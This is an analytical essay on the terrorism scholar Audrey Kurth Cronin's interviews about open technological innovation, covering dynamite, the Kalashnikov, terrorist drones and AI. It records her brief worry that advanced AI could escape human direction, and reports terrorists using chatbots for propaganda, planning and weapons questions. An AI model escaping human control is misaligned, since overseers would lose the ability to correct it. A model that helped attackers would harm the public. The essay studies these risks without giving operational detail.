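# Audrey Kurth Cronin's interviews and podcast appearances on technology and terrorism

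## Cronin's argument and the interviews in which it was made

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of terrorism and international security. She received her doctorate from Oxford in 1985, worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and advised members of Congress on terrorism at the Congressional Research Service in 2003 and 2004. She then directed studies for Oxford's programme on the changing character of war and taught strategy at the National War College. She was later a professor at George Mason University and American University, and has directed the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology since January 2023. Her best-known book, *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), uses data on 457 groups active since 1968 to identify six ways terrorist campaigns end, including negotiation, the loss of a leader and a turn to ordinary crime.

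*Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* (2020) starts in the 1860s and examines which inventions end up with violent non-state actors, and why. A non-state actor is any person or group acting without a state's authority; here the term covers terrorists, insurgents, militias, private armies and lone attackers. Cronin argues that they adopt technologies the public can already buy and modify. In her view, digital technology has made the present more like the age of dynamite than like the Cold War.

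### The interviews

Cronin explained the book to different audiences, mostly between December 2019 and April 2022. The first interview was on the New Books Network, for people who follow academic publishing. *Selling Terrorism Online*, for students and general listeners, is an episode of Big World, a podcast from the American University school where Cronin then taught. Its web page has a full transcript but no date. The episode was probably recorded around the start of 2020, since the host, Kay Summers, congratulates Cronin on making *Foreign Affairs*' list of the best books of 2019 and mentions protests "as recently as 2019".

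In March 2020 Cronin was the guest on The Europe Desk (2020), a Georgetown University podcast for people interested in transatlantic relations. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Europe Desk Interview* (2020) is a lightly edited transcript of part of the conversation. That November she set out the historical argument for a popular audience in a conversation with the historian James Rogers on History Hit's World Wars podcast. The machine-generated transcript of that episode garbles several dates, including those of President McKinley's assassination (1901) and the Wright brothers' first powered flight (1903).

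The written record of the later appearances is thinner. Center on National Security's *Power to the People* (2021) is an event notice, without a transcript, for a panel at Fordham University's law school on 25 February 2021. It lists two other speakers, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Clint Watts, a former FBI agent. Your Undivided Attention's *The Dark Side Of Decentralization with Audrey Kurth Cronin* (2022) has only show notes. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media, makes that podcast, and TED Tech's *The Dark Side of Decentralization* (2022) brought the same episode to a wider technology audience in May. Most of the takeaways in the notes are unattributed, so they could be either the hosts' or Cronin's. Two are explicitly Cronin's: an account of three trends that define the present, and rules for discussing dangerous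 technology without creating an information hazard (a risk that spreading information will help someone cause harm).

The Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Dynamite to Drones*, a 48-minute episode from 8 April 2022, is also accompanied only by show notes. The podcast is for scholars of insurgency and the soldiers who deal with it. Cronin's fellow guest was Major General Patrick Roberson, who had commanded the special operations task force against Islamic State in 2018 and 2019.

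Other appearances relate less directly to the book. Cronin gave the Covey lecture at Loyola in 2019 and testified to the House Armed Services Committee in March 2021 on extremism in the armed forces. *War in the Digital Age, With Audrey Kurth Cronin*, a 2022 episode of The President's Inbox, was about technology in Russia's war in Ukraine. In June 2024 she spoke about Hamas on CNN, and Carnegie Mellon has since quoted her on protecting the energy infrastructure that companies are expanding for AI.

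The most searching objections to the history came in print. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) reviewed the book at length in *Roundtable XII-14* for H-Diplo, a scholarly network for international history, and Cronin replied in the same roundtable.

### Dynamite and the choice of period

Cronin's argument to Rogers compares the present with two earlier periods. During the Cold War, states controlled the most important new technologies, above all nuclear weapons. Cronin calls this closed technological innovation. The late nineteenth century was a period of open technological innovation, when individuals, hobbyists and firms could buy powerful new technologies, change them and find new uses for them. Cronin considers the present a period of open innovation too, although much of its technology originated under closed innovation. She told American University that the internet, satellite positioning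 and the parts of a smartphone came largely out of government-funded research from the 1960s to the 1980s. The number and variety of people around the world with access to them is new.

She had a second reason for going back so far. Good data on terrorism begin around 1970, and specialists who work from them mostly conclude that terrorists are conservative and stick to guns and bombs. In the reply to Law and colleagues, Cronin says she wondered whether that conclusion only reflected the short period studied. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a blog post for Norway's defence research institute, she writes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place in a different technological setting, and that she could learn little about her question from the two decades of terrorist innovation after them.

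This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on the last fifty years, but a weaker reason to base them on the 1880s instead. Two periods can be alike in how freely people buy and adapt inventions and still differ in almost everything else that affects violence, including how well police forces share information across borders.

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. He wanted an explosive safer to handle than nitroglycerine and stronger than gunpowder, and his customers were in mining, construction and the railways. Armies had little use for dynamite because their priority was long-range artillery, for which it was too unstable, so terrorists got ahead of the military in using it. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories. But, as Boyd Brown recounts in his review for the roundtable, competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to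 restrict a product that industries relied on. In Cronin's data, attacks rose as the price fell.

The telegraph could carry news of a bombing to another continent within a day, and cheap mass newspapers brought it to millions of readers, some of whom were looking for a method. Anarchists already had a doctrine, "propaganda of the deed", which held that a violent act could spread a political message better than a pamphlet. An international anarchist convention endorsed it in 1881. Every well-reported explosion therefore publicized both the cause and the weapon.

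Cronin counts bombings in fifty-two countries between 1867 and 1934. Different groups took up the practice as it spread. In Russia, the revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Clan na Gael, an Irish republican organisation based in the United States, was involved in bombing British cities over the next few years, and anarchists set off bombs in Paris in the 1890s. In 1920 an explosion on Wall Street killed more than thirty people. These attackers had no common programme or leadership, but they could all buy the explosive and read in newspapers what others had done with it.

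Cronin extends her account to 1914, making the modest claim that the bombings and assassinations destabilised governments and contributed to the conditions that led to the First World War. Even so, she credits dynamite with a good deal, although many of the assassins who shook governments in those years used older weapons. An anarchist stabbed President Carnot of France in 1894, and others shot King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley in 1901. At Sarajevo a conspirator's bomb missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Gavrilo Princip killed him later that morning with a pistol. The conspirators had obtained their weapons with help from Serbian officers, so the attack that triggered the war depended more on a state's arsenal than on the open market.

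Luigi Lonardo raised a more general difficulty in a 2021 review for *Terrorism and Political Violence*. He found the explanation of why terrorists adopt particular technologies unilluminating, because Cronin implies that economic conditions or easy access lead to greater violence but does not explain how. The chronology gives his complaint some support. Cronin herself traces propaganda of the deed to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before Nobel patented dynamite, so the wish to terrorise came first and dynamite can only have helped people act on it. The relation between dynamite's price and the number of attacks also does little to show that dynamite caused the violence, since it grew cheaper in the same decades that anarchist movements grew larger.

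But Cronin is not a technological determinist. Jennifer Spindel, another of the roundtable's reviewers, points to passages in which Cronin denies that a technology dictates a strategy and attributes most revolutions in warfare to changes in society. Elsewhere Cronin speaks of "new triggers for old passions". On this reading, her theory is about who can act on a grievance and explains little about where the grievance came from. That is a narrower claim than the book's subtitle implies, but a much easier one to defend.

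### The Kalashnikov

The second historical case, the AK-47 rifle, fits the scheme less neatly. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s as a closely guarded secret, and Stalin refused to share it even with North Korea during the Korean War. Newspaper readers abroad first saw it in a photograph of an insurgent during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Nikita Khrushchev then used it to win friends. Because the ruble was worthless outside the Soviet Union, the rifle became, in Cronin's account, a kind of Soviet currency. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making their own, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission.

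The Soviet government opened this technology by deciding to distribute the rifle, and nobody had to repurpose it. Matthew Ormsbee, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book in 2020, questioned the idea that inventors such as Nobel and Kalashnikov could not have foreseen violent uses. That idea is hard to sustain for Kalashnikov, who designed an infantry rifle. Moscow did fail to foresee who would end up with the rifle, and insurgents used it against several of the regimes that produced it. The case helps explain what happens once a cheap, durable, simple weapon is everywhere, but it is less useful for understanding how consumer goods become weapons, which is the process Cronin fears today.

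As evidence of the Kalashnikov's effects, Cronin cites the Correlates of War Project, an academic database of conflicts. Rebels beat state forces in 34.9 percent of cases between 1900 and 1949 and in 55 percent after 1950. She warns that the rifle is only one reason for the increase, and the figures don't isolate its effect. After 1950, European empires were also giving up their colonies, and the two superpowers were supplying insurgents with money and training as well as rifles.

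Deborah Avant, a political scientist who also contributed to the roundtable, asked why the book singles out dynamite and the Kalashnikov rather than, for example, other small arms. Cronin answers that Kalashnikovs are five to ten times as widespread as the next most common firearms, the American M-16 family, and that the rifle appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. More usefully, she points out that the book also examines explosives that failed to catch on, including guncotton and gelignite. Comparing them with dynamite guards against the danger of studying only two successes and assuming that whatever they share caused them to succeed.

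### Which technologies spread, and what they add

From these cases, and from Clayton Christensen's work on how simple, cheap products overturn established industries, Cronin builds a theory of lethal empowerment. The phrase is her name for the growth in the harm that individuals and small groups can do when suitable technologies become widely available. The book gives twelve marks of a suitable technology:

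- it is accessible, cheap and simple to use;
- people can carry it, conceal it and buy it easily;
- it is effective, has more than one use, and lends itself to uses nobody expected;
- it belongs to a cluster of other emerging technologies;
- it has symbolic resonance;
- it is not at the cutting edge.

Cronin told Georgetown Security Studies Review's interviewers that terrorist groups tend to adopt a technology in its second and third waves, once it is established. This surprises people who expect terrorists to want the newest technology. Clusters of technologies matter too, because dynamite would have had only local effects without the telegraph and the newspaper.

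Avant objects that almost everything on the list also describes inventions that do good. Every consumer electronics firm hopes to sell a cheap, portable, easy-to-use device with many uses. The criteria are therefore better for ruling out technologies, such as nuclear weapons, than for picking the next dynamite from among thousands of successful products. Spindel questions symbolic resonance in particular, because a terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people, whereas a fighter with a raised Kalashnikov makes an unmistakable image. Either symbolism matters less than it did, or attackers now get it from the film of the attack rather than from the weapon.

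In Cronin's account, lethal empowerment has three parts, each of which once required a state's resources. Mobilization is gathering people to a cause, reach is projecting force at a distance, and integration is coordinating different systems. According to the show notes of Your Undivided Attention, Cronin thinks the intersection of the three defines the present moment, with social media providing mobilization, quadcopters (small four-rotor drones sold to consumers) and similar devices providing reach, and AI and other tools providing integration.

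The list also shows where the analogy with the nineteenth century stops. Newspapers gave anarchists some power to mobilize, but somebody still had to take the dynamite to the target, and no bomber of the 1880s could coordinate separate machines. If Cronin is right about reach and integration, the past is a poor guide to how much damage a technology will do, though it still helps in understanding how the technology spreads.

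Mobilization has the most evidence of the three. According to the book, Islamic State used social media to help draw more than 40,000 recruits from around the world. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher for al-Qaeda, distributed sermons on cassettes and CDs before reaching a far larger audience on Facebook and YouTube. Cronin told American University that live streaming is a dangerous addition because attackers can now publicise their violence while committing it. She also said that recruiters borrow the methods of online marketing by targeting susceptible communities and using emotional triggers to hold attention.

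Some of the evidence, however, weakens this argument. The book describes a young woman, "Alex", with whom an Islamic State recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype. Spindel observes that this is slow, expensive work, and gives little reason to expect digital tools to increase recruitment sharply. Cronin conceded a related point on Big World, saying that protests gathered quickly over social media rarely bring political change without deep organisation behind them. A violent group needs fewer people than an uprising does, so this may limit it less, but it still has to find, vet and keep them.

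Reach rests on a shorter record, mostly Islamic State's drones, and integration is still largely a forecast.

### What the history leaves out

Randall Law, a historian of terrorism who introduced the roundtable, admired the book but regretted that Cronin organises her history around the political scientist David Rapoport's "four waves" of terrorism: anarchist, anti-colonial, New Left and religious. Law objected that the model barely acknowledges terrorism's origins in the French Revolution and omits the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, which the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials carried out in the decades after the American Civil War. He added that Cronin's framework does not really depend on the model.

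That may be too generous to the book. White supremacists in the South used guns and rope, which were not new, and relied on officials who took part or looked away. If the biggest campaign of the period needed no open technological innovation, then such innovation explains how only some kinds of terrorism spread, and a history that begins with dynamite will overstate technology's importance. Cronin replies to the three reviews but not to Law's introduction. She does repeat that modern terrorism began in the nineteenth century with propaganda of the deed, the starting point Law disputes.

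Spindel argues that the book dwells on jihadists at the expense of more general questions, such as why some messages inspire global movements while others stay obscure. She suggests that Italy's Red Brigades, the left-wing militants of the 1970s, would surely have done much as Islamic State did if they had had Facebook accounts. Cronin accepted the criticism. She had written during the war in Syria, when Islamic State was the most innovative terrorist group in its use of accessible digital technology, and the early examples came from there. But she had arranged the book by technology rather than ideology, and it also covers white supremacist attacks, the far right's sharing of files for 3-D printed firearms, and Russia's online encouragement of domestic extremists in other countries.

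Cronin had already widened her examples by the 2020 Georgetown interview. She named right-wing terrorism as a rising threat on both sides of the Atlantic and worried that right-wing and Islamist groups were provoking each other. The wider range of examples helps her theory, because a pattern that holds across mutually hostile ideologies is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

Cronin told Spindel that some messages spread because malicious people and authoritarian states choose to amplify them, often for the chaos they may cause rather than for their content. That is plausible for some of the material that Russian troll farms have pushed. On this account, states are again promoting violence by non-state actors, much as Moscow did when it gave away its rifles.

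## Whether the threat from drones and other new weapons is exaggerated

In March 2020, Emily Traynor Mayrand, one of The Europe Desk's interviewers, asked Cronin how much groups such as Islamic State really use robotics and AI. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's transcript, she said talk of emerging technology can seem strange after an attack like the one near London Bridge the previous November, when a man killed two people with knives. She didn't mention a more recent example, the stabbings in Streatham, south London, a month before the interview.

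That November, James Rogers asked more directly whether people exaggerate the threat from drones. He gave the example of Gatwick airport, where reported drone sightings in December 2018 stopped flights on and off for three days and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers. No one was injured, and the police never identified a culprit.

### The case for doubt

Someone who wants to kill strangers has good reasons to avoid new technology. A knife requires no practice, supplier or purchase that might interest the police. Vehicles are as easy to find and can be far deadlier. In 2016, a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice. A consumer drone can carry very little by comparison. *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), an assessment of Islamic State's drones by the risk consultancy RANE, concluded that they were more precise than mortars or heavier artillery but did less damage.

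The casualty figures support those who doubt the threat. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, used open sources to identify 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state actors between 2006 and 2023. Where he could find the number of deaths, the average was 0.79 per attack. That average overstates how deadly the drones were, because two attacks in which the attackers also fired missiles account for about 200 of the 494 deaths. Without those two, the average falls below 0.5.

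Cronin did not dispute that attackers often use simple weapons. She told Mayrand that some new technologies were already in use and that it was better to anticipate others than to confront them after the next great tragedy. She added that individual attackers since the nineteenth century have tended to choose tools they think will get attention, and that the media give far more attention to a new technology. Terrorists also want political effects, so a weapon may suit them well even if an army would find it inadequate.

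The appeal to foresight is reasonable but hard to test. It applies equally to threats that never arrive, and governments can't prepare for all of them. The claim about attention is easier to examine, and Cronin offered an example. On Yom Kippur in October 2019, a far-right gunman tried and failed to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, then killed two people nearby. Some of his equipment had 3D-printed parts. Cronin called him "very ineffective" and thought he would have done more harm without the printed parts, but said his wish to use them to get attention "tells you something".

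It does tell us something about his motives, but as evidence of danger, Halle supports the doubters at least as much, because by Cronin's own account the new technology made the attack less deadly. It is also unclear whether the printed parts brought much publicity. The attacker struck on the holiest day of the Jewish year and streamed the shooting live, and either would have put him on front pages around the world.

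### Islamic State's drones

Cronin's main example, Islamic State's use of drones, is stronger. She said that the group used more than a hundred quadcopters against civilians during the coalition's campaign of 2016 to 2018. She added that they were ineffective against military forces, and that the group was "never trying to be effective against those forces". Its aim was to intimidate civilians.

Cronin's number is, if anything, low. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, puts the group's drone bombings in Iraq and Syria at between 60 and more than 100 a month at their peak in spring 2017. Haugstvedt attributes 257 attacks to Islamic State over the whole period, fewer than Rassler's monthly rate would suggest, probably because many bombings were never reported individually. Neither gives a total for Islamic State's attacks on civilians, so Cronin's exact claim is unconfirmed.

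Civilians certainly died. Iraq Body Count, a project that documents violent deaths in Iraq, lists 13 people killed in residential areas, including women and a child, in its record for 11 February 2017, *Thirteen by bombs in north Mosul*. Its entries for 10 February, 18 February and 20 February add seven more deaths, including three women at a market. Each entry relies on a single news report. Even so, 20 deaths in eleven days are hard to reconcile with the total given by military officials cited by Rassler, who believed that the group's drones had killed "more than a dozen" people in all. A Mosul surgeon estimated that same month that his hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day with drone injuries. Four weeks at that rate would be 280 people, almost a third of all the injuries in Haugstvedt's worldwide data for 18 years. Either the surgeon's estimate was high or open-source counts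 miss many of the wounded.

Cronin was wrong, however, that Islamic State had no military purpose for its drones. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day in early 2017 when the group flew 70 drones and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". A soldier fighting the group near Raqqa told French journalists that its drones targeted supply lines and ammunition depots every day. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, found that militants in general use drones to disrupt their opponents' command and logistics and to slow troop movements. Across all groups in Haugstvedt's data, military targets account for half of all attacks and about two-thirds of those with a known target.

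The drones did frighten people in Mosul, where one resident said, "You can't leave the house without checking the sky every single second." The group exploited this fear. According to IntelCenter's *Islamic State (IS) Weaponized Drone Attacks in Iraq & Syria*, the group released five videos and 135 photographs of drone attacks in the 30 days after it announced the programme in January 2017, and had released none before. This is much better evidence for Cronin's point about novelty and attention than the Halle attack is.

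But the fear did not stop Islamic State from losing Mosul that July and Raqqa in October. By September, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven a month. The programme had depended on territory, workshops and a bureaucracy that gave pilots four-page forms to fill in, and its buyers had obtained equipment from at least 16 companies in seven or more countries. Islamic State governed several million people, so its success with drones is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do with the same quadcopter.

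Yemen's Houthi movement is a better example of drones having large political effects. Haugstvedt attributes 431 attacks to it, including every recorded attack on commercial shipping and 88 percent of those on civilian airports. Its attacks in the Red Sea, with missiles as well as drones, led major shipping companies to send their vessels around Africa. But the Houthis had Iran's help. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of all the attacks in the data, so state sponsorship, rather than open technological innovation, accounts for much of the early history of armed drones.

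### Late to the technology, early to its use

Cronin told Mayrand that terrorist groups are "never at the very cutting edge", yet she told Rogers that terrorists had out-innovated armies in small explosives. Both claims can be true if terrorists adapt existing technology rather than invent it. Nineteenth-century bombers did not invent dynamite, but they found a use for it that armies had overlooked. Likewise, Islamic State bought consumer drones, which were already a mature product, and was the first to turn them into weapons on a large scale.

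Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025), in *On the Horizon*, describe the history of terrorists' drones as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. Hezbollah became interested in drones after Israel used them against it in the 1990s, and Iran helped it build a programme. Islamic State's burst came between 2014 and 2018. Most other groups then copied its methods without improving on them much. The main exception was the Houthis' long-range drones. Russia and Ukraine adopted techniques similar to Islamic State's and greatly expanded them, and terrorists are now likely to copy the results.

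The distinction makes Cronin's two statements consistent, but it also makes the first much less reassuring. If terrorists are late only to the invention, a government may have very little time to prepare, because the product is already on sale and the new use can appear within months. A government that hears that terrorists are late adopters may conclude that it has longer.

### Police, counter-extremism and Ukraine

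Mayrand also asked whether emerging technology only arms terrorists or also helps to counter them. Cronin said it does both. She had tried to write a balanced book, but gave more space to the dangers because so much public discussion was enthusiastic about the benefits. Police forces had already adopted facial recognition. The advertising tools that help extremists find recruits on social media also help deradicalization programmes to find people who might listen to another point of view, and to spread counter-arguments. She thought governments were "way behind the curve" in this last use, partly because recruiters move promising contacts to encrypted services as soon as they can. She also thought facial recognition raises civil liberties questions whoever uses it.

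Three years later, Cronin (2023) gave her fullest account of open technology as a defence in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation Are the Key*, a commentary on the war in Ukraine. She credited much of the country's survival to how quickly its citizens, companies and army combined commercial technologies. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people used a government app to report Russian activity. By May 2022 the army had 6,000 commercial drones for surveillance. Software merged civilians' reports, satellite images and drone footage into a shared picture of the battlefield. Cronin considered this combination more important than any single weapon.

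The book warns about small groups gaining these same three capacities, mobilization, reach and integration. In Ukraine they helped a democracy resist a larger army, which suggests that open technology favours whoever has many skilled and motivated people. A terrorist group seldom has as many as a country does. Ukraine also had a government, telecommunications companies and billions of dollars in foreign aid. The case is therefore much better evidence of how much open technology can add to a state's power than of how far it can replace that power.

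Cronin warned in the same commentary that criminals and authoritarian regimes were watching and would use these technologies against innocent targets. Some transfers of these technologies have been deliberate. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports from late 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence supplied about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government that December.

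### Seven rules for talking about it

Anyone who warns of such dangers in public may give somebody an idea. The show notes from Your Undivided Attention list seven rules that Cronin follows to avoid this:

1. Discuss only methods that people have already tried and that reputable sources describe.
2. Never suggest a specific new means of attack that someone could easily act on.
3. Leave out the tactics of extremist attacks unless the details are already widely known.
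4. Never sensationalize attacks or attackers.
5. Avoid arguments that feed extremists' own conversations in dangerous ways.
6. Avoid alarmism, and never inflate the overall threat of violence.
7. Offer frameworks and shared solutions as well as describing the problem.

Her remarks on Halle fit the rules well. She mentioned the 3D-printed parts but didn't detail how the attacker made or used them, and she called him ineffective, which is not the reputation he wanted. But the first two rules make it harder to answer Mayrand. Cronin's case depends on anticipating what terrorists have not yet done, which she won't describe. Listeners hear about past attacks, many of them unimpressive, and have to take the rest partly on trust. Her restraint is worth this drawback, but a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced by the interviews.

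### What has happened since

The warning that armed drones would spread has held up very well. *What's driving conflict today*, by ACLED, which monitors political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures rise even faster, from none to 61 to 333.

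Drone attacks by armed groups began later in Africa. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 there in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Two groups based in Mali, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM and the separatist Azawad Liberation Front, carried out more than half of them. A Reuters report published by Daily Sabah in November 2026, *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*, described insurgents adopting methods used in Ukraine, much as Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage had predicted.

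The spread of drones in Myanmar fits Cronin's theory better than the Houthi case does. Opponents of the military government adopted drones quickly. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute this to commercial components, freely available knowledge and informal networks for sharing it. This matches Cronin's definition of open technological innovation almost exactly, although many people would call these fighters a resistance rather than terrorists.

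Deaths from terrorism have not risen overall as drone use has grown. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links JNIM to more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years and also reports a fall in deaths from terrorism worldwide. Drones may still matter more than the number of people they kill directly suggests. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones to disable cameras and observation posts along the Gaza border, which helped its fighters get through and kill about 1,200 people.

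The recent growth is concentrated in places that already had wars, insurgencies or powerful cartels. In Western cities Mayrand's objection still applies. For example, the attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 drove a pickup truck into a crowd. This could change. Hambling (2025), in *Moving Targets*, points out that drones pose little operational risk to their users, whereas someone who attacks a crowd with a knife can expect to be shot or arrested. Defending a city may also be harder than defending a front line. Rassler and Hummel, in *From the Editors*, summarize Hambling as arguing that there is no good single solution even on the battlefield, and that defenders elsewhere are less ready and may lack permission to engage a drone at all.

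## How much artificial intelligence changes the threat

On The Europe Desk, Alistair Somerville, who interviewed Cronin with Mayrand, asked whether policymakers had focused too much on artificial intelligence and too little on other emerging technologies. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's transcript, Cronin replied that AI deserved the attention because its most advanced form could have "truly existential implications for humanity". She meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. She said serious worry about AGI was "probably many decades" off, but work on ethics, good practice and how people and machines interact had to begin at once. Otherwise, she said, AI would continue on its own trajectory, which could become threatening.

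The other half of Cronin's answer was closer to Somerville's suspicion. She said people overlook the dangers of technologies that "just look cool to us now" and seem full of promise. Her examples were quadcopters and 3D printing, and she wanted governments to confront these risks "now, if not yesterday".

Only the second half follows from her book, because AGI in 2020 was not a cheap, established product that anyone could buy. Cronin worried that AGI could escape human direction, whoever owned it. Her remark that AI has "its own trajectory" is also hard to reconcile with her argument in the book that technology doesn't dictate what people do.

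### "Many decades"

Cronin's timescale was common in 2020, but it now looks too long. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in computer science depended. Lance Fortnow described the computer-checked proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel cited progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind.

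Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. There are good reasons to be cautious about extrapolating from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones.

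Even so, 2040 is only twenty years after the interview, and full automation is probably a more demanding standard than AGI. Cronin was also estimating when people should start to worry seriously, and that should be well before the technology arrives. Her advice to start building frameworks immediately has therefore held up much better than her estimate, and it makes sense on either forecast.

### Who gets the attention

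On Big World, American University's podcast, Cronin complained that very few people were thinking about how ordinary individuals, some of them terrorists, could use digital technologies. She said people were thinking instead about what these technologies meant for business and for relations between states, particularly the AI competition between the United States and China, which she considered "extremely important".

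Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, makes almost the same complaint six years later in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026). He argues that the security debate focuses on superintelligence, conflict between states and new biological weapons. Security specialists tend to study states. AI companies see the government as both a customer and a regulator, so they benefit from stressing the issues governments care about most. Fishman declares a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers.

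This neglect was less obvious by the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported warnings about both technologies, and the House Intelligence Committee had just published a review that discussed "Black Swan" risks from AI. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* (Lawson, 2026) objected that similar talk of technological doom had helped distract the United States from Islamist extremism in the late 1990s.

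Adam Hadley, who founded the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, raised a more practical objection in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* in July 2025. He said that his organisation was tracking 400 websites that terrorist groups almost certainly owned or ran, and that very little was being done about them. He thought the debate over generative AI was crowding out such basic work. Hadley's organisation works to remove terrorist content, so he could be expected to give that priority, but the websites already exist and many of the AI threats don't. Somerville had a similar worry about quadcopters.

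### Few remarks on generative AI

Cronin has said very little in public about generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. In the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Good Fight*, an undated interview from her time at Carnegie Mellon, her one comment on AI is that machine-learning tools can help organisations sort through large amounts of data. Her official biography, Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, lists AI with robotics and biotechnology among the accessible innovations that empower non-state actors, but it does not quote her on this. She may have said more in the public discussions she has hosted and moderated for her institute. Carnegie Mellon has recordings of many of them.

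Cronin's strongest claim about AI and small groups dates from March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the show notes of Your Undivided Attention, she thought AI and other tools for integration could give small groups "unprecedented destructive power". The phrase may be the hosts', and it is hard to reconcile with her rule against inflating the threat.

### What terrorists do with AI

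The documented uses of AI so far are less dramatic, and most are for propaganda and translation. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, followed Islamic State's supporters online and first saw them making images with generative AI in about 2023. After the group's attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued about whether it was permissible to use tools trained on unbelievers' data, and later videos blurred the presenter's face.

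In June 2025, the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but soon retracted the statement. Its advice on using chatbots was mostly banal, such as asking them for halal business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the group a larger audience, more recruits or more violence.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) suggests why. Everyone, including the terrorists' opponents, can now produce more material, but people have no more time to look at it. Radicalization also remains a social process that nobody has shown how to automate.

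Chatbots may matter more as companions than as tools for producing propaganda. Spindel's objection that online recruitment is slow and expensive applies much less to a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that radicalization and virtual mentorship may be AI's most socially significant effect. In one early case, Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend before police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. No terrorist group had built the chatbot, and the case doesn't establish that he would have stayed at home without it.

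The evidence on AI's use in planning attacks is growing but still thin. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna. Investigators found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT logs, but no imminent plot. According to the CSIS brief, Indian prosecutors allege that the main accused in the Delhi bombing of November 2025 used YouTube as well as ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon, so the chatbot's contribution is hard to isolate. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the late-August arrest of a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

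Byman and Subrahmanian expect artificial intelligence to make less able attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and a chatbot can do little to calm a frightened attacker. Modest gains can still lead to more deaths where many people are already attempting attacks.

There is even less evidence that AI is helping groups with integration. Some researchers suspect that JNIM already uses open AI models to help modify its drones, but Broekaert and Clarke think more evidence is needed. They found no clear evidence that Islamic State had used AI-enabled drones or fully autonomous weapons.

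The most important evidence on the other side comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, who did fieldwork in the country's northeast, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that Boko Haram has integrated AI into combat and its daily operations. In the podcast episode *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (2026), Juelich and Field discuss how the group uses AI for weapons design, tactics and technical support, and how it adopted the most advanced models before most governments did.

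This is hard to reconcile with the view that terrorists mostly use AI for pictures and translation. The difference may partly reflect where researchers looked. Broekaert and Clarke searched the public channels of Islamic State's main chat server in English, French, Arabic, Pashto and Urdu. Fighters in northeast Nigeria mostly speak Kanuri or Hausa and have little reason to describe their working methods on that server. Glazzard and colleagues cite the fact that only 13 percent of people in neighbouring Chad use the internet as a reminder that digital technology is less widespread than people in rich countries assume. But an armed group needs only a few members with internet access.

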